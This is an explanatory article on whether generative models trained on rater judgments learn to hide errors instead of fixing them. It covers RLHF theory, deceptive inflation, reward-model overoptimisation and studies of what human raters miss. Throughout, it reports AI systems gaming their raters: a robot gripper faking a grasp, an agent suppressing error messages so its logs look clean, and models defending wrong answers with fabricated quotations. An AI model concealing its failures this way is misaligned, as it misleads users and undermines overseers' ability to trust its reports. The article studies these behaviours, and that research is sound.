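# Do generative models learn to hide their errors from raters rather than fix them?

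## How raters shape a model, and what counts as hiding an error

A generative model is a program that produces text, code, images, video or speech on request. It first learns from existing material. Developers then usually train it further on judgments of its own output, and they use judgments again to choose which version to release. These judgments come from a rater, which may be a paid annotator, a user, another model or a suite of automatic tests. An output can earn a better rating because it contains fewer errors or because the rater no longer notices its errors.

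The second possibility turned up as early as 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. OpenAI doesn't say how often the robot did this, so the case is an anecdote, but it illustrates how a robot's ratings can improve without any improvement in its grasping.

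### From ratings to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method behind these robots in the same year. A contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie, or declared the pair impossible to compare. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. Even at that speed people could not rate everything, because this kind of training can need thousands of hours of experience, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots did. A second neural network, the reward model, therefore learned to predict their choices and stood in for them. It gives every clip a total score $R$, and it treats the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

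$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The policy, the part of the system that acts, then changes its behaviour to raise the predicted score. Meanwhile, raters receive new clips and the reward model keeps updating. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

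Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random human mistakes, by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Such mistakes average out over many comparisons. But when most raters make the same mistake, such as thinking that a hand in front of an object is grasping it, the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Forty contractors supplied the human part. They wrote model answers, which the system first learned to imitate, and they ranked alternative outputs for a reward model to learn from. That reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and here no person graded anything; the reward model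 did all of it. This sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual notation, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it stood at the start, and training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the reward model's average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with $\beta$ setting its strength. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on outputs that resemble the ones it learned from. No term measures correctness directly, so correctness counts only to the extent that raters noticed it and the reward model learned to reward what they noticed.

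Several variants change who or what supplies the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. They showed that the best possible $\pi$ for the objective above satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt that last term cancels, so one can train directly on pairs. Each update makes the answer that people preferred likelier and the answer that they rejected less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The method is simpler, but the raters' choices define the target exactly as before. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, who study raters that see only part of a model's work, conclude that the resulting incentives to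 mislead carry over to direct preference optimisation.

Developers can also replace human raters with model judges or automatic tests. A model judge is a language model, or a model that handles both language and images, prompted to grade another model's output. It is cheaper than an annotator, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training target then becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Automatic tests, such as unit tests for code or answer checkers for mathematics, are exact about what they check but don't cover anything else, including how the model reached its answer. Developers now mix human and automated feedback. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes crowd workers who choose between outputs, and graders in training that may be language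 models or fixed rules.

Ratings do further work once training is over. Before OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts, the company went with the users, and three days after the launch it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and their anger. Flattery is a different fault from a hidden error. But the case makes plain that approval can pick a worse model from among finished candidates, quite apart from what it does during training. (Here it did both: the update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal.)

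### True quality, the verdict and the training signal

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explicitly separates three quantities that must be kept apart to tell whether an improvement is real. True quality is whether the output does what the task called for. The rater's verdict is a person's judgment of the output under ordinary conditions, usually made in a hurry. The training signal is an automatic score meant to approximate that verdict. Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they use a gold label, which is the best verdict available, from experts without a time limit or from exhaustive tests.

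In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the gold label counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 tests on average. The verdict came from a student who had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their own choosing. Wen and colleagues had found that such students wrote 2.4 simple tests per program, so their training signal rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two students' verdicts and only 0.49 between the gold label and the verdicts. The training signal therefore matched the students' verdicts fairly closely, and better than correctness did.

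Many accounts use only two quantities. Wang and colleagues, for example, compare a true objective with a proxy and define the gap as the difference between them. That is enough to describe reward hacking, which is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It is too coarse for studying hidden errors, because a model can exploit its training signal without misleading any person. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation system that learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing barely readable text that any reader would have rejected. They argue that misleading people is more harmful, because people cannot reject what they fail to recognise as bad. They also argue that it is harder to bring about, because training optimises the automatic signal, so the model learns to mislead people only if the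 same trick also works on them. A claim that a model hides its errors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rater. A program written to pass two tests can have faults that those tests miss but an engineer reading the code might spot at once.

### Repair and concealment

Repair means that a model's output scores higher because it has fewer errors or does more of the task. RLHF can produce repair. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human raters counted these fabrications, so the figures include only those they noticed. But the raters could check each answer against the text, so a drop that large is much more likely to come from repair than from better-hidden errors.

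Concealment means earning a higher score because the rater sees fewer of the failings. How much training favours concealment over fixing errors depends partly on how many wrong outputs the rater catches. Concealment can happen through omission, which leaves out the part where a failing would show; masking, which leaves the error in place but makes it harder to see; or persuasion, which argues convincingly for a wrong output. Most of the examples below are invented for illustration.

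| Route | Text | Code | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A contract summary skips the clause that the model misread | A data-cleaning script silently drops the rows that it cannot parse | A portrait of a pianist ends at the wrists, so no malformed fingers appear |
| Masking | A wrong date sits deep inside a long, orderly paragraph | An installation script discards its own error messages | The simulated gripper hovers in front of the object and hides the gap |
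| Persuasion | An answer backs the wrong option with invented evidence | A confident comment above a faulty loop explains why it covers every case | A diagram with a wrong label has the finish of a textbook plate |

The installation script comes from a deliberately simple example by Lang and colleagues, in which an agent has to install software for a graphics card and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. When the log is clean, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried it, failed and hid the failure. If the rater trusts clean logs too much, the agent gets a higher reward for hiding the failure than for leaving it visible. One could call this omission, since a line is missing from the log, but it fits better under masking if the output is the computer that the user gets back, which still has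 the broken installation.

The clearest examples of persuasion are in the answers that Wen and colleagues examined after training. The model defended wrong choices with cherry-picked or fabricated quotations and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. A later attempt to replicate their main result failed, so these answers illustrate persuasion but are little evidence of how readily training produces it. The category fits images least well, because an image seldom contains an argument. Its persuasiveness comes mostly from polish, which overlaps with masking.

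Omission needs the most care because it may leave no false statement in the output. Suppose a user asks for a company's history with the date of each merger, and the model returns a smooth general account with no dates. A checker who counts false statements finds none, even though the user didn't get the dates. If one version of a model makes ten claims with two errors and the next makes three vague claims with no errors, the error count has improved, but the model may just be doing less of what people asked for. Detecting this requires measuring how much of the task the model completed.

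Leaving something out is not always concealment. A model that deletes a shaky claim the task never required has fixed the error, and one that tells the user it could not establish the dates has disclosed its failure. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You*, illustrated the difficulty in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Someone who asks for a name on page 79 of a phone book will know less if the system does nothing than if it reads the page aloud, which raises the question of whether doing nothing is deceptive. Emmons and his co-authors settled on two restrictions. They compare the system with one that does the task as well as possible, and they count only beliefs that bear on how well the task went. Judging whether a model has left something out likewise requires specifying what the task called for.

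Anthropic's audit of its own models similarly has separate scores for false claims that a task is complete, failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important, and failures to disclose the model's own bad or lazy work. A model could improve on the first score and get worse on the other two.

### Why no intention is needed

The definition of concealment does not depend on what a model wants or knows. Suppose a model gives some wrong answers with glaring errors and others with errors that are easy to miss. The rater rejects the glaring ones and accepts many of the others. Training makes the accepted answers more likely, and the process repeats with a new batch. After enough rounds, the remaining wrong answers are disproportionately those with errors that raters overlook. The process does not require the model to represent the rater, let alone plan against one. A milder version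 occurs without training whenever someone generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, includes neglect of unmeasured quality in its definition of reward hacking, and notes that this neglect can arise without a malicious agent. Wang and colleagues describe how it arises when scores do not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. If a valid proof and a fabricated one receive the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce, optimisation drifts towards fabrication. They also argue that models trained this way come to treat the evaluator as a target to game. That is a much stronger claim, and the drift towards fabrication can occur even if it is false.

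Even the formal work that uses the word "deceptive" leaves intention out. Under Lang and colleagues' definition, a system shows deceptive inflation if, compared with one that is truly best at the task, it leads raters to overestimate its work by more and also looks better to them. Emmons told Filan that this definition is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes" and covers whatever a system finds by trial and error. His example was a robot that opens a refrigerator door, leading a confused owner to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. If this happens once, it is just a misunderstanding, but if opening the door reliably earned a thumbs-up, the robot would learn through training to do it often.

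Whether a model also means to mislead is a separate question that requires different evidence. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they study "unintended", but they mean unintended by the developers, so the label doesn't settle whether the model intended it. One source of evidence is the reasoning that models write out as they work. Anthropic had another model search the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5.1 for passages about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, it found them in most of the long agentic coding episodes, and the rate rose little during training. Anthropic does not think most of the flagged episodes involved gaming the grader. A model can write about its grader and still do honest work, and the gripper in front of the camera created an illusion without writing anything.

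## When optimisation favours hiding over fixing: the theory

The simplest model of the problem has a rater who looks at outputs one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Let $e$ be the error rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong, and $c$ the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the rater recognises as wrong. If the rater accepts every correct output, the only rejections are the wrong outputs that the rater catches, so

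$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - ec.$$

If 40% of a model's outputs are wrong and the rater catches 60% of those, the rater rejects 24 outputs in every 100 and approves 76, of which 16 are wrong. Training can raise approval by lowering either the share of outputs that are wrong or the share of wrong outputs that the rater catches.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Uncaught errors per 100 outputs |
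|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 76% | 16 |
| Fewer errors | 24% | 60% | 85.6% | 9.6 |
| Errors harder to see | 40% | 36% | 85.6% | 25.6 |

Anyone who selects on approval has no reason to prefer either improved model. Users would notice a difference, because the model with better-hidden errors now passes more of them on to users than it did before training.

In this formula, lowering the error rate by one percentage point raises approval by $c$ points, and lowering the catch rate by one point raises it by $e$ points. At the starting values, the incentive is 0.60 for fixing errors and 0.40 for hiding them. On a harder task, where 60% of outputs are wrong and the rater catches only 20% of those, it is 0.20 for fixing and 0.60 for hiding. Fixing errors adds little there because the rater already approves most wrong outputs.

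Real raters also reject some correct outputs. If they reject a share $f$ of them, the approval rate becomes $1 - f - e(c - f)$. A point of repair then raises it by only $c - f$, while the reward for escaping detection is still $e$. A rater who catches 60% of wrong outputs but also rejects 30% of correct ones therefore rewards repair half as much as one who catches the same share and never rejects correct outputs.

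### Repair can lower the catch rate too

The catch rate can fall even when a model only fixes errors, so a fall does not by itself show concealment. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong outputs above contain obvious errors, which the rater catches 75% of the time, and 10 contain subtle ones, which the rater catches 15% of the time. The rater then catches 24 of the 40, or 60%. If the model learns to avoid 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rater catches 9 of the 20 wrong outputs that remain. The catch rate drops to 45% and the false positive rate rises from 40% to 55%, although no output has become harder to judge and uncaught errors have fallen from 16 to 11.

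A rising false positive rate therefore does not by itself prove concealment, which matters for interpreting Wen and colleagues' experiment on human raters. If the tasks and raters stay the same, repair alone cannot increase the number of uncaught errors per 100 outputs.

Training tends to produce this composition effect because fixing an obvious error raises approval five times as much as fixing a subtle one. If the rater discards every output it catches and the model learns to reproduce the rest, obvious errors fall from 30 outputs per 100 to about 10 after one round. Subtle errors rise from 10 to about 11, because the rater accepts 85% of them, compared with 76% of all outputs. Once average approval passes 85%, subtle errors decline too. After ten rounds, only about 3% of outputs are wrong, but nearly all of those errors are subtle, and the false positive rate has risen from 40% to about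 85%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similarly hopeful conclusion for a widely used training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, they find that it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards and $J$ is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This $J$ equals $c - f$, the reward for repair in the approval formula. As long as it is positive, wrong answers die out and the checker's mistakes only slow the process. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and corrupted the rewards at random, accuracy began to fall instead of rise at about $J = 0$, as predicted.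 *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, uses the same factor to describe how errors weaken the training signal.

Random mistakes indeed seem to cost little. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly passed 5% of bad programs and wrongly failed 5% of good ones. The score was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. (The runs used a single random seed, so the smaller differences in its results mean little.)

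But the mistakes of real checkers are not random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with test suites that had natural gaps. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any of three model families, which fits the theory. But their share declined in only one family, and close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Training can therefore keep rewarding the same bug on the same kind of problem even when the average looks harmless.

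Rad and colleagues' result also requires the model to produce a correct answer at least occasionally. If it never does, their equation predicts no change, because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. But if some errors are harder to spot than others, training can still favour the subtler ones. If we remove the 60 correct outputs from the earlier example, leaving 30 obvious and 10 subtle errors, and repeat the rounds of discarding, approval rises from 40% to about 85% within five rounds, even though every answer is still wrong. On tasks beyond a model's ability, hiding errors may be the only way to get a better rating.

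### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues analyse a case where the rater misses failings because they are out of sight. In their model a run of a task is a sequence of states $s$ with a true value $G(s)$. The AI system sees everything, but the rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which sequences might lie behind it. The run's apparent value is the average over those possibilities:

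$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The probability that a rater prefers one run to another follows the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used, but it depends on the runs' apparent values. A reward model trained on the assumption that raters saw everything will therefore learn $G_{\text{obs}}$. Training then maximises its average, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when it should maximise the average true value, $J$.

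Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates runs, counting zero for any run that the rater does not overestimate, and let $E^-$ be the corresponding figure for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The approval formula is the special case in which a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater is always certain. Then $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the approval rate, $J$ is the share of outputs that are correct, and $E^+$ is the share that are wrong but not caught. In the opening example these are 76%, 60% and 16%.

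Deceptive inflation means that both $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher than under the reference policy, the policy that is truly best at the task. Lang and colleagues define a second failure, overjustification, in which both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower than under the reference policy, so the policy gives up true value to correct an unfairly low opinion of its work. Emmons gave Filan an example from childhood, when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, saw him working.

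Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $E^+ - E^-$ must increase, which can happen only if $E^+$ rises or $E^-$ falls. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. With $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ for the best-looking one and $\Delta$ for the evaluation error $J_{\text{obs}} - J$,

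$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \geq J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}}).$$

A worse policy can rank above a better one only if the error in its favour is larger by at least the difference in their true values.

The agent that discards its error messages shows how this works in numbers. Installing the graphics driver is worth 1 point. Installing a second package, CUDA, adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it visibly fails. A hidden failure subtracts $5 + r$, because the user dislikes being kept in the dark. When the log is silent about CUDA, the rater believes with probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. A visible failure leaves the run with a value of $-4$, while a hidden one appears to be worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. Hiding therefore wins whenever

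$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, so even a rater who suspects a cover-up two times out of three would train the agent to hide its failures. If the installation works half the time and $p_H$ is 0.5, an agent that leaves the messages visible earns 3.5 points on average and appears to earn the same. Hiding them lowers the true average to 3 but raises the apparent average to 4.5.

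Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose that CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will punish this choice. Training then favours an open attempt to install CUDA, worth $-2.5$ on average, because the attempt leaves a record. This is called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, training doesn't find the best policy at any level of suspicion.

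In a companion example, the NumPy package produces no message when it installs successfully. If the installation works half the time and a longer log loses the user 1 point, the agent gets its best rating by skipping the installation whenever the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a missing message means success. This is pure omission, since the agent does less work and the rater guesses favourably about what the log doesn't show.

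Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations, and in the CUDA example the agent switched from hiding to openness exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about how people behave, because the simulated rater followed the assumed rule. They used the same simulations to test a possible remedy, which was to give the training procedure information about what the rater can see and believes. This led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to recover what the rater wanted.

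The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, observations fully determined by the state, and a rater who averages over possibilities as prescribed. More importantly, it assumes that the rater doesn't know the learned policy. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy would judge its average value correctly even without observing anything, and the incentive to hide errors would vanish. The result therefore applies to raters whose beliefs lag behind the model's behaviour, which is probably normal because people give ratings while the model is still changing.

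The theorem also compares two ideal end points. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not analysed how training reaches the best-looking policy, and that he believed the theorem would fail with an arbitrary reference policy. The theorem therefore does not show that a model misleads raters more after RLHF than before. The formal model is about missing observations, so it does not cover a rater who sees the whole output but lacks the time or skill to check it, although Emmons had such raters in mind too.

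### Over-optimised reward models

Lang and colleagues give the reward model unlimited data, so the only mistakes it can learn are the rater's. With limited data, it also makes mistakes of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training exploits those additional mistakes. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

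At first the large model's score rose along with the small model's. Then it peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (the same measure of drift that the RLHF penalty uses), the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{or} \quad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model's size and data. Under the first formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data made the decline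 milder. The drift penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Ordinary random error in the reward model would slow the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a more obvious example, in which a reward model had come to score apologies highly and the language model persistently produced them until training collapsed.

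The pattern does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and its relatives, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the large reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of rating data. With $M$ comparisons and a drift budget of $K$, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

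$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues tested the role of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as reward models, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%, ignoring constants. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

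In these over-optimisation experiments, the large reward model stands in for the raters' verdict, so a falling score means that the raters themselves would like the outputs less. Endless apologies, for example, do not deceive anyone who reads them. The experiments therefore did not measure whether models learn to fool their raters, although people often cite over-optimisation as evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out cases where labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and give the example of the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball.

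The distinction matters for the remedy. Developers can collect fresh human ratings during training and use them to update the reward model. Wang and colleagues report that this slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less. The updates bring the training signal closer to the raters' judgement, including its blind spots.

### The cost of hiding compared with fixing

Approval depends on $e$ and $c$, but what training does also depends on how far the same effort can move each of them. Suppose that a small amount of training could lower either the error rate by $a$ points or the catch rate by $b$ points. Repair then raises approval more if

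$$ac > be.$$

With an error rate of 40% and a catch rate of 60%, optimisation favours hiding only if hiding is more than 1.5 times as easy to learn as fixing. On the harder task, with an error rate of 60% and a catch rate of 20%, it favours fixing only if fixing is more than three times as easy to learn as hiding. None of the theories above specifies $a$ or $b$.

Research on how people respond to tests has the same unknown. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who can raise their scores by improving or by gaming the test, and identifies when a scoring rule can induce real improvement. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the relative difficulty and effectiveness of improvement and gaming alone determine the overall pattern of behaviour. Moving the pass mark changes who games the test but not that pattern.

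Repeated testing can favour improvement over gaming. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), nobody improves for a single test if a unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming. But people who face a series of tests, care about later ones and keep part of what they have learned behave as if improvement took only $(1 - \beta\gamma)$ times as much effort, where $\beta$ is foresight and $\gamma$ is retention. If both are 0.9, people may choose improvement even when it takes five times as much effort as gaming. This doesn't clearly favour repair in generative models, because although a model that learns to solve a kind of problem can use the skill on many prompts, a confident tone carries over to new prompts just as easily.

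*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than people care about. It builds on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. It adds that the problem grows without limit as AI agents gain tools, but this assumes that aspects of quality multiply with every combination of tools while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Even if that is right, neglecting what nobody measures is different from hiding it. A model may write code that is hard to maintain simply because no test checks for that, and an engineer who opens the file will still see the problem.

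How easily a generative model learns to fix or hide its errors depends heavily on what it already does. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model sometimes produces, so the model should learn fairly easily to fix its errors on a problem it solves one time in three, but may be unable to on one it never solves. Hiding is limited in the same way, because a rater cannot reward an agent for discarding its error messages if the agent has never done so.

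## What human raters overlook

Whether a model benefits from hiding an error depends partly on what raters already miss. Researchers can measure this without training a model, by showing people a fixed set of outputs and comparing their judgments with gold labels. Such studies can show which errors raters miss and what makes those errors easier to miss, but not whether a model has learned to exploit these weaknesses.

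### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began by examining what an overall rating captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from existing datasets. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

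Their second experiment varied the style of the answers. Hidden instructions told five models to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex technical language, and a further set of answers had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of outputs with a factual error were:

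| Requested style | Crowd workers' estimate | Hosking and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught only about a fifth of the outputs with factual errors when the models had no style instruction, less than a tenth in the assertive set, and at most 57% in the cautious set. The crowd judged the assertive answers the most accurate, although they contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones. Complex language had little effect on how many errors the crowd marked.

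The exact catch rates are uncertain. The experts' figures cover only about 50 to 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two outputs. The experts were the researchers themselves and knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. They seem to have relied on first impressions instead. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a claim false.

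Assertive answers received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

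Raters who would usually notice a refusal may well miss a plausible wrong answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tracked refusals and wrong answers in 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (BigScience) families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and practical work such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected a person to fail at it.

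The larger models, and those that developers had tuned to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose as fast as errors did. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty rather than easy ones, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level.

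Zhou and colleagues' definition of "avoidance" includes not only admissions of ignorance but also text that nobody could read as an answer, which the untuned models often produced. Much of the change was therefore from useless text to wrong answers, and some of the tuned models' remaining avoidance was more informative because the models said they didn't know. The change still matters for ratings, because raters catch nearly every non-answer but only some plausible wrong answers.

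In a separate survey, participants, most of them not experts, judged whether the models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions, and although they recognized that these questions were hard, they didn't reject more of the answers. They accepted few enough errors to suggest a safe operating range only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relying on human oversight of these models is a hazard.

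This comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. The GPT models differ in age, size and training, and the later ones also have filters on their output. Three pairs of LLaMA models and six pairs of BLOOM models allow better comparisons, because the models in each pair had the same initial training. But the tuned LLaMA models had RLHF together with several kinds of safety training, and the tuned BLOOM models had no human feedback, only further training on examples of many tasks. The tuned BLOOM models also avoided fewer questions and made more errors, so teaching a model to attempt whatever it is asked may be enough to produce the shift. The survey also tracked missed errors by question difficulty, so it doesn't establish that a tuned model's errors are harder to spot than an untuned model's.

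### Polish without knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on conversations with ChatGPT, most of which people had shared online. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, this training lowered the largest model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

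The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style. Those trained on the most data used an authoritative tone in 98% of their outputs, up from 57% before the training. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did too 81% of the time, up from 13%. Gudibande and colleagues argue that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in answers written this way.

Some of the high ratings were deserved, however, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and imitation fixed that. The crowd workers also didn't rate answers to Natural Questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often raters catch errors. It shows only that a model can get ratings close to ChatGPT's despite a large gap in knowledge.

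The experiment also bears on how easily a model can learn polish compared with accuracy. General conversations moved the style almost all the way to ChatGPT's without improving factual knowledge. But when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers instead, its score rose from 20 to 27. Accuracy could improve too, but it needed training data aimed at the task. (Neither result shows what a model would learn from ratings, because these models learned by copying.)

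### Explanations and length in newer studies

These three studies used models from 2023 or earlier. More recent experiments have tested whether people catch errors in newer models' output, and how an accompanying explanation affects this.

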